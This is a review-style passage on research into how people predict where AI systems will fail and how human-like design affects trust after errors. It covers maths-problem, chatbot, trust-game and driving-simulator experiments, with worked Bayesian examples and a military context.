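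Johnson puts the risks first, arguing that people mistake a machine's speed and accuracy for tactical competence, and that soldiers who overrate it will leave too much to it. He adds that an enemy could exploit the habit by training drones to show misleading human-like cues or to hide useful ones. He also associates human-like interfaces with a weaker sense of responsibility, which may lead people to blame the machine when it malfunctions. A team that does this may not look for its own part in the failure.

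People can become complacent about a machine without humanising it. In his later commentary, Johnson gives the example of drivers who went faster and followed more closely when their cars had anti-lock brakes. Presumably none of them thought of the brakes as a person. They became complacent because they expected the brakes to work. Johnson also allows, in the same commentary, that human-like behaviour in a machine might make the people who work with it seem more responsible rather than less.

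The two sides agree on several points. Cappuccio and colleagues call the evidence that humanising leads to risky behaviour scarce and anecdotal. Johnson also calls it anecdotal and doesn't think it justifies a ban on human-like design. The evidence for the benefits is no better. Cappuccio and colleagues admit that there is little data on whether human-like signals would help a convoy, and appeal to the practical experience of designers. Both sides rely on training and monitoring. In practice, they disagree about whether a soldier who has learned to read a machine's intentions can stop doing so when it fails, and neither paper offers a test of that.

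### Asking people

Much of the military debate goes back to bomb-disposal robots. Cappuccio and colleagues repeat well-known stories from Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers gave the robots names and genders, one team asked for its damaged robot to be repaired rather than rebuilt with new parts, and at least one soldier risked his life to save a robot from enemy fire.

Julie Carpenter, whose work both sides cite, did more systematic research. For her doctorate, she interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel, 22 men and one woman. Some had named their robots, and many described anger or sadness when one was destroyed. They said these feelings did not affect their work. Some also described the robot as an extension of themselves and felt that its technical limits reflected badly on them. People rarely think of a colleague this way, and it might lead operators to look to their own handling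 of the controls for the cause of a failure.

These interviews are good evidence of attachment but a poor guide to what soldiers expect of their robots, because a team can hold a funeral for a robot and still know exactly which kinds of stairs make it fall. Carpenter has suggested that attachment could lead soldiers to make risky decisions, such as to protect a robot, but they could do so however well they understood the robot.

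Survey estimates of how many people humanise machines vary widely with the question. In a 2003 study that Waytz and colleagues cite, 79% of people said they scolded their computer when it didn't do what they wanted, and 73% said they cursed it. In 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT was capable of subjective experience, and 67% saw at least some possibility that it was. In a nationally representative US survey by the Sentience Institute that year, about one in five adults believed that some existing AI systems were sentient.

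These three estimates measure different things. A person can swear at a printer without having any view about whether it has a mind. Colombatto and Fleming's figure includes people who thought machine experience very unlikely but wouldn't rule it out, while the Sentience Institute asked about belief. Both 2023 surveys also predate today's chatbots, so the current figures could be quite different. Respondents to both were members of the public, few of whom supervise a machine that could hurt somebody.

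Even an accurate figure for belief in machine consciousness would be weak evidence of how operators handle failures, since they may not act on the beliefs they report. Cappuccio and colleagues would expect such a gap, because they think people's quick reactions to a machine are partly independent of their considered opinions of it. Questionnaires and interviews mostly collect considered opinions, and the bomb-disposal teams who said in interviews that attachment made no difference to their work were judging their own performance from memory.

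Surveys also tend to ask about machines in general or in ordinary conditions. A respondent has time to remember that a robot is a machine. The same person with a robot stuck beside a live bomb has less time and a stronger wish to know what it will do next, and the experiments by Waytz and colleagues suggest that this could make her humanise it more. Researchers would have to ask her to predict the robot's errors to find out whether she also expects the wrong ones.

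## Experiments on predicting where a machine will fail

Researchers can test whether people mispredict a machine's errors by paying them to guess which tasks it will get right. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) did this with school maths problems in *Human Learning about AI*. They also built a mathematical model of human projection, the assumption that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the machine. The model gives a standard for how much a single failure should change someone's expectations.

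### How much one failure should count

The model starts from how examiners judge students. Each student has an overall ability, $\theta$, and each task has a difficulty, $\delta$. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. One standard curve with these properties is the logistic:

$p(\theta, \delta) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$

A student has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals her ability. Suppose her ability is either 2 or 0, with both equally likely, and she attempts either an easy task (difficulty −1) or a hard one (difficulty 2).

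| Task | Chance of success, ability 2 | Chance of success, ability 0 | Belief in high ability after a failure | Belief in high ability after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 73% | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Hard | 50% | 12% | 0.36 | 0.81 |

The belief that a student is able starts at 0.50 and changes by Bayes' rule. An able student fails the easy task about 5% of the time and a weak one about 27% of the time, so the chance that a student who failed it is able is 0.047 / (0.047 + 0.269), or 0.15. Failing the hard task lowers the belief only to 0.36, because able students fail it half the time.

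The belief about ability then changes the prediction for every other task. Before seeing any results, an examiner would give the student a 31% chance of passing a hard task. That falls to 26% if she has failed another hard task, and to 18% if she has failed an easy one.

This is sensible for students, but not for a machine that finds different tasks hard. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person attributes to a task, when the machine is doing it, as a mixture:

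$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$

Here $\delta_H$ is the task's difficulty for people, $\delta_A$ is its real difficulty for the machine, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. Suppose a task's difficulty for people doesn't affect its difficulty for the machine, and both tasks have $\delta_A = 0.5$.

| Degree of projection | Belief in high ability after failing the easy task | After failing the hard task |
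|---|---|---|
| Full ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Half ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| None ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A person who does not project gives the two failures equal weight. A person who projects fully reacts too strongly to failure on the easy task and too weakly to failure on the hard one.

The analyst using the vehicle-finding software made her mistake after the software had succeeded. In the model, seeing it find the truck under the netting raises her probability that it has high ability from 0.50 to 0.81, but raises her expectation that it will succeed on easy tasks only from 84% to 91%. So most of her confidence about the truck on snow came before this success, because she had already classed that image as easy. Telling her which images are hard for the software would help more than teaching her to draw more cautious conclusions from one impressive success.

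Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error in itself, since somebody who knows nothing about a machine has to start from some assumption. They derive $\lambda$ from how reliable her information is about which tasks are hard for the machine. The less reliable it is, the more she relies on which tasks are hard for people. If that is right, an operator who gets better information will project less, even if the machine seems as human to her as before.

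### 414 maths problems

Dreyfuss and Raux's tasks were 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They defined a problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults recruited online who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the adults, but its errors were almost unrelated to theirs. The adults got about 95% right in the easiest tenth of the problems and 21% in the hardest tenth, while ChatGPT got around 80% right at every level of difficulty.

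Next, 911 people predicted how ChatGPT would perform, and another 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would. Each participant solved ten problems and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had got each one right. Accurate predictions earned them a small bonus. Participants gave ChatGPT a chance of around 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. These predictions were too high for easy problems and too low for hard ones.

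Dreyfuss and Raux also ran two other systems on the same problems, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, which makes a useful comparison possible.

| | Change in success rate for every 10 points of human difficulty |
|---|---|
| What participants expected of a person | −6.6 percentage points |
| What participants expected of ChatGPT | −3.2 |
| ChatGPT 3.5's real performance | about −1 (could be zero) |
| GPT-4's real performance | about −1 |
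| Bard's real performance | about −3 |

Bard's success rate fell with human difficulty about as steeply as participants expected ChatGPT's to. Had they been predicting Bard, they would have overrated it overall but got the slope roughly right. GPT-4 solved well over 90% of the problems, which left few errors to predict. The lasting result is that people use human difficulty to predict how a machine will perform. How far this misleads them depends on the machine, and ChatGPT 3.5 is an old one. Dreyfuss and Raux say their figures don't describe the best current systems, though they cite later work that still finds mismatches between what is difficult for people and what is difficult for AI systems.

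Participants expected difficulty to matter half as much for ChatGPT as for a person. This looks like partial projection, but it could also mean that they thought ChatGPT was good at maths, since a strong student is fairly likely to solve even hard problems. Dreyfuss and Raux compared the predictions for ChatGPT with those made about people by the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about them. That group expected a drop of 3.5 points for people, almost the same as the drop predicted for ChatGPT.

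In the last part of the experiment, participants saw the result of one more easy or hard problem, then revised their prediction for a different, hard problem. As the model predicts, success on a hard problem raised expectations of ChatGPT by an estimated 13 percentage points more than success on an easy one. Failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one, compared with 11 points when people were judging a person. The effect was therefore weaker after failures, which is where recovery begins. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people also reason directly between similar tasks, so that failure on an easy problem seemed less relevant to the hard problem they had to predict.

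The design may have encouraged projection, because all the participants had just tried the problem themselves. An operator glancing at a list of alerts isn't reminded in this way of what people find hard. The experiment also didn't vary how human ChatGPT seemed, so it can't show whether humanising affected the result.

### Morgan and the black box

Their next experiment did vary this, and tested a prediction about how people divide work between a machine and other people. Someone who projects fully thinks that whichever is better at one kind of task, the machine or people, is better at all of them. If she sees the machine beat people at hard tasks, she will conclude that it also beats them at easy ones, and will hand over everything. If the machine does worse than people on the tasks she sees, she will hand over nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that she never settles on splitting the work,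 even when that would be best. She can always settle on handing over nothing, because she then never sees the machine perform and has no reason to change her mind.

The experiment used two kinds of maths problem. People got 78% of the "blue" problems right and 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI got 66% of both kinds right. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time, either to a person or to the AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who should do ten more problems of each colour. The best plan was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

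Fifty-nine participants worked with an AI called Morgan. It had a human-like logo, its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the instructions described its behaviour in the active voice. The other 58 worked with a "black box", which the instructions described in the passive voice and without reference to a human.

| | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI everything (over-adoption) | 34% | 15% |
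| Chose the best plan | 55% | 73% |

Of the studies in this section, this one bears most directly on the claim that humanising a machine gives people the wrong idea of where it fails. It assigned participants at random, kept the machine's success rates the same across groups, and used a decision that had a right answer. Participants' expectations differed as the theory predicts. In the Morgan group, those who expected the AI to do well on one colour tended to expect it to do well on the other, while in the black-box group the two expectations were unrelated by the end.

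However, the result is less secure than the percentages suggest. These 117 people were a second sample. In the first, with 150 people in the Morgan group and 159 in the black-box group, the black box also reduced over-adoption, but it did not lead more people to choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think this was because many participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so they told the second sample that the blue problems were at grade-school level and the green ones at high-school level. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for better decisions, as opposed to less over-adoption, comes mainly from the smaller sample.

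It is also unclear what caused the difference. The name "black box" tells people that they can't see how the thing works, so it may have acted as a warning against assuming anything. If so, removing Morgan's name and logo without adding that warning might have had little effect. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux still found a difference of about 20 percentage points after adjusting for these expectations, so they can't be the whole explanation. Dreyfuss and Raux assumed, based on earlier research, that human-like presentation increases projection. The intermediate step, that participants come to think of Morgan as a kind of person, is an inference.

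Over-adoption also lowered the expected score only slightly, so participants had little incentive to make the effort of splitting the work. With the best plan, a participant could expect 14.4 successes out of 20, compared with 13.2 from giving everything to the AI and 10.1 from giving everything to people. Participants also never had to catch an error or take over from Morgan in the middle of a problem.

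### Car seats and baby food

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied projection outside the laboratory, with an AI chatbot called Dewey that answers questions on a website for parents. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the user's and shows its stored answer, which a person has already checked. When Dewey fails, the user gets a good answer to a different question.

Some of these failures are stranger than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about whether to put the seat in the front or the back of the car is useless, but a person could have misunderstood the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. The researchers found five such pairs of failures in real conversations. In each pair, the users had asked the same thing in different words, and parents rated the two answers as equally useless but one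 misunderstanding as much more reasonable than the other.

In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents each saw the chatbot Dewey give three good answers and then fail twice. About half saw two reasonable misunderstandings, and the rest saw two unreasonable ones. Both groups lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy, but the drop was 80% larger in the group that saw the unreasonable failures. Afterwards, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the group that saw the unreasonable failures used the chatbot (about 6 people), compared with 3.3% of the other group (about 15).

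Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the strange errors were poor evidence about Dewey, because it measures similarity differently from a person and most of its answers are very useful. But the participants had seen only five answers and couldn't know how Dewey worked, so their reaction may have been a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong.

The pattern is still awkward for operators because, if they react as these parents did, the failures that reduce their trust most will often be the easiest to catch. A parent who asks about car seats and gets baby food will spot the error at once, but advice on where to install the seat looks like an answer at a glance. The experiment supports this pattern only as a point about projection. Dewey looked equally human to both groups, so the result can't show that a less human-like chatbot would have lost less trust over the same errors.

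### Predicting what a machine will choose

Many tasks, such as negotiating and investing, have no single right answer, and someone who lets an AI agent do them for her has to predict what it will choose. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, gave 300 Americans problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. In one, participants decided how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. The chatbot was GPT-4o, but participants didn't know that.

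On average, participants gave away 27 of the 100 tokens. They predicted that the chatbot would give 32, and it gave 49. In a game where each player gains by betraying the other but the two do best jointly by cooperating, 57% of the participants cooperated. They expected the chatbot to cooperate 51% of the time, and it did so 10% of the time. In all nine problems that participants had also faced themselves, their average prediction was only 8% to 20% of the way from the average human choice to the chatbot's actual one.

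Participants also projected their own tendencies onto the chatbot. Generous people expected it to be generous, and people who took risks expected it to take risks. This held even for a giving problem they hadn't faced, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. Another 300 people, who predicted what other participants would choose, projected their own tendencies to a similar degree. But their predictions were much more accurate, since other people are like them on average.

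He and colleagues show in theory that this sort of misperception can make improving the machine harmful. Suppose that a person loses 1 unit by making a routine choice herself without much thought, and loses the square of the AI's bias by letting it choose. If she sees only half of the bias, she will underestimate the second loss by a factor of four. With a bias of 2.1, she thinks that she would lose 1.1 by delegating, so she makes the choice herself and loses 1. If an update reduces the bias to 1.9, she thinks that she would lose only 0.9, so she delegates and loses 3.6. Dreyfuss and Raux's model similarly implies that when a machine improves steadily, people who project start using it too late and then use it for too much. Neither result comes from observing real users over time.

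These predictions were about preferences rather than errors, so they don't show that people misjudge where a machine will fail. But they are relevant to diagnosis, because an operator who asks what the agent was trying to do will probably begin with what she would have tried to do.

### Which abilities people expect to go together

Operators often have to judge a machine on one kind of work after seeing it do another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such judgements. People saw an answer to one question and judged whether whoever gave it would get another question right. They generalised selectively; as Dreyfuss and Raux describe the findings, people drew conclusions from maths about physics but not about literature. He et al. add that people predicted well when judging another person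 and poorly when judging a language model.

Vafa and his co-authors also found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. People see the stronger model answer many hard questions correctly, so they trust it with others that it gets wrong, whereas the weaker model fails often enough that they stay cautious.

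People don't always expect a machine to have the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had participants answer questions alongside either another person or an AI and repeatedly judge how their teammate was doing. Participants expected the AI to perform better than a person on average, and to vary less from one type of question to another.

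An operator who expects an AI to be uniformly competent is thinking of it as a machine, so making it seem less human could reinforce that mistake. The finding also fits the maths experiment, where people expected ChatGPT to do better than a person and its performance to drop less on harder problems.

### A null result with diagrams

If people expect a machine to find the same tasks hard that humans do, its failures on easy tasks should put them off more than its failures on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 US adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger diagrams with forks. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most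 complex ones.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of \$0.50 if it drew the right one. The computer picked a random price for each diagram, and participants paid that price only if it was no higher than their bid. Under this rule, it makes sense for participants to bid what the chance is worth to them.

More errors led to lower bids, with an average of \$0.27 after one error, \$0.24 after three and \$0.21 after five. People bid slightly less after seeing errors on easy diagrams (\$0.23 on average) than on hard ones (\$0.25), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had preregistered their prediction that the diagrams' difficulty would have a clear effect, which makes the null result more credible.

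This evidence counts against the idea that easy errors drive people away from a machine in general, but it counts less against projection, for three reasons.

The bids were an imprecise measure. If the tool kept succeeding as often as in the demonstration, the chance to use it was worth about \$0.45 after a demonstration with one error and \$0.25 after one with five. The bids fell by only 6 cents between these two cases, although the value fell by 20. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some may have doubted their own skill more than the tool's.

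The expected effect was also small. In the maths experiment, failure on an easy problem lowered people's estimate of ChatGPT's chances about 5 percentage points more than failure on a hard one did. On a \$0.50 reward, that difference is worth 2.5 cents, but Anthis and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents.

Most importantly for operators, the main comparison averaged the bids for simple and complex diagrams. A participant who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams and learned the pattern perfectly should bid little for simple diagrams and a lot for complex ones. Someone who saw it fail on complex diagrams should do the reverse. Their averages could be identical, and could also match that of someone who had learned nothing about where the errors were. So the comparison shows how much people wanted to use the tool, but not whether they knew when to use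 it.

Two other results point towards an effect. Before and after the task, people answered a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, and their answers became less favourable after easy errors than after hard ones. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors also bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. The researchers found this only by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs repeating.

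### Expected patterns and learnable ones

To explain the null result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between alignment and clarity. A machine's pattern of success and failure is aligned if it fits what the user expected beforehand, and clear if the user feels certain about what the machine can do. They point out that people rely on a pocket calculator without hesitation even though, unlike a person, it is superb at arithmetic and can't do anything else. In their experiment, errors on easy diagrams were less aligned than errors on hard ones, but both patterns were about equally easy to notice. People may not mind an unexpected pattern of errors as long as it is regular.

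This distinction is helpful because it separates how human a failure pattern is from how hard it is to learn. Software that misses trucks in fog fails where a person would. Software that misses trucks on snow fails where a person would not, but an operator could learn the rule in a minute if told. Software that misses trucks because of some faint texture in the image also fails where a person would not, and the operator might never work out the pattern. More experience would help her in the first two cases but do little in the third.

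The researchers proposed the distinction after seeing the results, so the experiment did not test it. They suggest a follow-up in which the errors either occur at random or depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in the labels.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal et al., 2019), an older experiment, supports the claim about learning. Online workers decided whether to accept an AI's judgements about which objects from a production line were defective. The AI's errors followed a rule based on visible features of the objects. The researchers varied how simple the rule was, how many features the objects had, and whether the AI always failed when the rule applied or only sometimes. The workers did better when the rule was simple and the errors were consistent, and worse when the objects had more features. They learned the simple rules even though the rules were arbitrary and could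 not be guessed from what humans find difficult.

This suggests that a wrong first guess need not last. But there are two problems with carrying the idea over to operators.

Anthis and colleagues define clarity as a feeling of certainty. The analyst with the two trucks felt certain about the snow, but for safety, it matters more whether people's beliefs about the boundary are accurate.

Alignment and clarity are also harder to separate in real work. The participants who watched the diagram tool saw all ten results and then a summary, whereas an operator sees only the results she chooses to check. If the errors fall on images she thinks are easy, she can miss even a very simple rule, as did the analyst who checked only snowless scenes.

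### From lay users to trained operators

Nearly all participants in these experiments were members of the public working online, often for 15 minutes or less and for a few dollars. They had no training on the machine, and their mistakes could not hurt anyone. The results may still be relevant to a drone pilot or a controller.

Experience alone doesn't seem to stop projection, however. He and colleagues compared people who used generative AI at least two days a week with those who used it less. The frequent users projected their own preferences about as much, and their predictions were no more accurate, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate reduction in projection. Their experience was also quite different from training, because nobody told them when they had misjudged a chatbot.

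Expertise in the task doesn't guarantee a good mental model of the machine either. Dreyfuss and Raux cite two studies of professionals. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants access to GPT-4, and those who misjudged whether a task was within its abilities did worse than they would have without it. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists high-quality AI predictions, but their diagnoses became no more accurate because they gave the predictions the wrong weight. Experts could even be more prone to projection, since they have firmer ideas about which cases are hard, but this is speculation because neither study was designed to test it.

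However, the same experiments show that people can learn a pattern of errors that isn't human. After 60 problems with immediate feedback, 55% of the participants who worked with Morgan chose the best plan, despite its human-like design. A training course could offer far more examples and tell operators directly where the machine is weak, so they may start with better mental models than these participants did. But operators often get worse feedback in their daily work. Participants found out within seconds whether Morgan had succeeded, while an analyst may never find out that she missed a truck.

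The decisions also differed from an operator's. Giving Morgan all the problems is roughly like leaving a whole class of images unchecked, and turning away from Dewey after one strange answer is like switching off a machine that was still useful. The results are therefore relevant to how operators divide their attention and whether they keep using a machine after it fails. They can't show how fast an operator would notice a failure, whether she would find its cause, or how well she would take over.

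The findings probably apply best to operators in their first weeks with a new system, when they have little basis for predicting its failures except what they find hard themselves. Experienced operators are in a similar position whenever an update moves the error boundary. They may then be worse off than beginners in one respect, because they have good reason to trust a mental model that was accurate before the update.

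## Experiments on human-like design and trust after errors

An operator who has just seen her machine fail has to decide whether to keep using it. Human-like design could affect that decision even if it didn't change where she expects errors. For example, she might be slower to give up on a machine with a face or a voice, as people often are with a colleague who has had a bad day.

### Advice that gets worse

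The main evidence on how human-like design affects trust after errors comes from three experiments by de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost human*. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human agent, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Participants lost trust more slowly when the agent was more human-like. De Visser and colleagues call this resistance to breakdowns in trust "trust resilience".

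The effect was stronger under greater uncertainty. This makes sense because people who can see that advice is bad don't have to rely on their impression of the adviser. Human-like attempts to repair trust, such as apologies, largely erased the differences between the agents. Presumably they restored the most trust in the plain computer, which had lost the most. If so, removing a machine's face but keeping its apologies might not affect trust much.

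Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tried to repeat the result with a vocabulary task. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they made a guess alone, received an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice. Each person worked with four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The agents' accuracy fell in stages from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. Trust declined differently across the agents, but the researchers found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

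This weakens the 2016 finding but does not overturn it. With four agents at four levels of reliability, each combination had an average of six words, which is little data. Every participant also met all four agents, and people who have seen one adviser become unreliable may distrust the next regardless of its appearance. Hapsari and her co-authors published the study as a one-page abstract without effect sizes, so it is hard to tell whether they could have detected a modest difference.

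### When it pays to keep trusting

"Resilient" trust, which people lose slowly, is an advantage only if the machine is about to recover. In both studies the advice got worse, and by the end of the vocabulary task anyone who still trusted an agent was making a mistake.

Suppose the analyst discovers that her vehicle-finding software has just missed several trucks. The cause might be a batch of damaged images, in which case the next batch will be fine. Or it might be snow that will lie until spring. The software normally finds 95% of vehicles but only 50% on snow, and she finds 80% when she works by hand. For the next 100 vehicles, her choices look like this:

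| | Vehicles missed if she keeps using the software | Vehicles missed if she works by hand |
|---|---|---|
| The fault has passed | 5 | 20 |
| The fault is lasting | 50 | 20 |

If $p$ is the probability that the fault is lasting, she should keep using the software when

$5(1-p) + 50p < 20$

which means when $p$ is below one third. Resilient trust saves her 15 vehicles if the fault has passed and costs her 30 if it hasn't.

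A pleasant voice would make her more likely to keep the software in both cases, because the voice is unrelated to $p$. To estimate $p$ she needs a diagnosis, or at least a few checks on the next batch. The voice could still help on average if most faults in her work pass quickly and people tend to give up on machines too early. Whether they do would have to be tested in a particular workplace. The two experiments can't answer this, because in both of them the advice only ever got worse.

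### Expecting a machine to be perfect

There is some evidence that people give up too early on machines that seem like mere machines. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students use an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. The students at first thought the aid was reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation made them rely on the aid more, even when that was unwarranted.

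A common explanation, which Madhavan and Wiegmann set out in a 2007 review, is that people expect other people to make mistakes and so forgive them, but expect machines not to. The arithmetic behind this is worth spelling out, because it doesn't require anybody to feel warmly towards anything. Imagine two operators who both expect a machine to be right 95% of the time, but for different reasons:

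| | Operator who expects perfection | Operator who expects slips |
|---|---|---|
| 90% likely, in her view | The machine works and is always right | The machine is good and is right 97% of the time |
| 10% likely, in her view | The machine is broken and is right 50% of the time | The machine is mediocre and is right 77% of the time |
| Accuracy she expects at first | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy she expects after one error | 50% | 88% |

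Before the machine makes an error, the two operators trust it equally, and their trust is equally well calibrated. After a single error, the operator who expects a good machine to be perfect must conclude, by Bayes' rule, that it is broken. The other, who does not expect perfection, now puts the probability that the machine is good at 54% and keeps using it.

If a name and a voice lead people to expect slips, removing these human cues may cause operators to abandon a machine after one error that they should have tolerated. In the experiment by Kelly and colleagues, the participants who expected AI to be more accurate and more uniform than a person held a belief that could lead to this mistake. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, a "black box" label made people less likely to hand over everything, but this was caution before a failure and doesn't show that the label would make people more patient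 afterward.

However, people can expect occasional errors without humanising anything. Few people stop listening to weather forecasts after one is wrong, for example. An operator who knows her machine's usual error rate can stay calm after one error and notice when errors become too frequent, whereas a friendly voice only helps her stay calm.

Human-like design also does not reliably make people more forgiving of errors. In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust*, participants worked with an industrial robot that had either a human-like or a technical design, then saw it commit a fault that was either easy or hard to understand. They considered the human-like robot less reliable, which the researchers had not expected. Trust fell after either kind of fault, whereas the parents lost more trust in the chatbot Dewey after strange errors than after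 understandable ones.

Participants didn't see the human-like robot as more human, though, so humanising probably wasn't what lowered its perceived reliability. Perhaps human-like features look out of place on factory equipment.

### What people say and what they do

The studies so far are mostly about trust, but people who say they trust a machine may still ignore it. Kulms and Kopp (2019), in *More Human-Likeness, More Trust?*, measured both stated trust and use of advice. Participants worked towards a joint goal with a computer, a virtual agent or a human agent and could adopt its advice. They said they trusted the more human-like agents more, but how often they took the advice depended only on its quality.

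The participants' behaviour suggests that human-like design made no difference here. One likely reason is that they could judge the advice for themselves, so it is less clear that the same would hold for an operator whose machine detects things she can't. From the questionnaire alone, some readers would have concluded that the design was dangerous and others that it was useful.

What people say about a robot can differ from how they act with it, which makes larger bodies of research harder to interpret. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) conducted a meta-analysis of human-like design in robots, covering 78 studies with around 6,000 participants. They found a medium-sized benefit overall, but most of the studies measured how people perceived the robots. They found no positive effect on task performance. Making a robot more likeable may benefit the company selling it, but it may not help the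 person who has to notice that the robot has stopped working.

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* found that novices and people with financial knowledge responded differently to a human-like AI system. Its 1,256 participants used a system that supported financial decisions, with various human-like designs. Overall, participants who found the system more human-like trusted it more, and this trust was linked to seeing less risk in following its recommendations. Among participants with little financial knowledge, trust in the system's competence linked human-likeness to lower perceived risk. Among those with a lot of financial knowledge, participants who found the system more human-like saw more risk.

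That is mildly reassuring about trained operators, who are closer to the second group. But the analysis starts from how human-like each participant found the system, which the researchers couldn't assign at random. People who already trusted an adviser may have been more likely to describe it as human-like. Perceived risk is also an opinion, and a person can follow a recommendation they think is risky.

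### Ten countries and a trust game

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether human-like design causes trust. The researchers first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68% called the chatbot somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious to some degree. The survey question itself may have prompted many of the consciousness ratings, since fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned consciousness when asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not. They instead mentioned how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied.

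In a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, the researchers varied the AI's design. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, replied at varying speeds, wrote informally and was warm and curious about the user. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and stuck to the facts. Participants then played a trust game for real rewards, in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI.

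People rated the human-like version as more human, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and wrote more to it. But the number of points they entrusted to it was almost exactly the same, and the researchers could rule out a difference larger than a fifth of a standard deviation. This null result is much firmer than the one from the vocabulary task.

The effect of human-like design on trust seemed to differ between countries. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one of the human-like versions. With about 100 people per version in each country, the researchers call these comparisons exploratory, and they are too tentative to guide cockpit design.

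The chatbot never failed, so the experiment didn't test trust after errors. It also used a trust game, which measures whether people expect a partner to treat them fairly, rather than whether they expect it to be good at a task such as finding trucks. But people found the human-like version no more intelligent or competent than the other, which may help to explain the conflicting results elsewhere. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust didn't change for this reason, and that human-likeness raises trust only when people also think the machine is capable and shares their goals.

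### A car called Iris

A driving experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, fits this suggestion. One hundred people used a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. The voice gave roughly the same information that the experimenter read to people in the unnamed self-driving car.

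Six minutes into the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers made the crash practically unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. They recorded participants' heart rates and had students watch videos of the participants and rate how startled each one looked.

| | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanising (0–10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
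| Liking (standardised) | −0.49 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Stated trust (standardised) | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash (standardised) | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the vehicle (standardised) | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The clear difference between Iris and the nameless self-driving car was in how calm people were during the crash. The differences in liking and stated trust could both be due to chance. The paper's main conclusion is that humanising the car increased trust, but calling calmness trust takes some interpretation. A familiar voice might soothe a driver without changing what she thinks of the car's driving. The two measures of calmness were also only weakly correlated (0.28).

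The researchers measured humanising by asking drivers how smart the car was, how well it could sense its surroundings and anticipate events, and how well it could plan a route. A driver could rate Iris highly on all of these without thinking of it as a person. The finding that humanising accounted for the rise in trust is therefore close to a finding that people trusted the car more when they thought it was better at driving. The result is still interesting because the two self-driving cars drove equally well and differed only in name, gender and voice.

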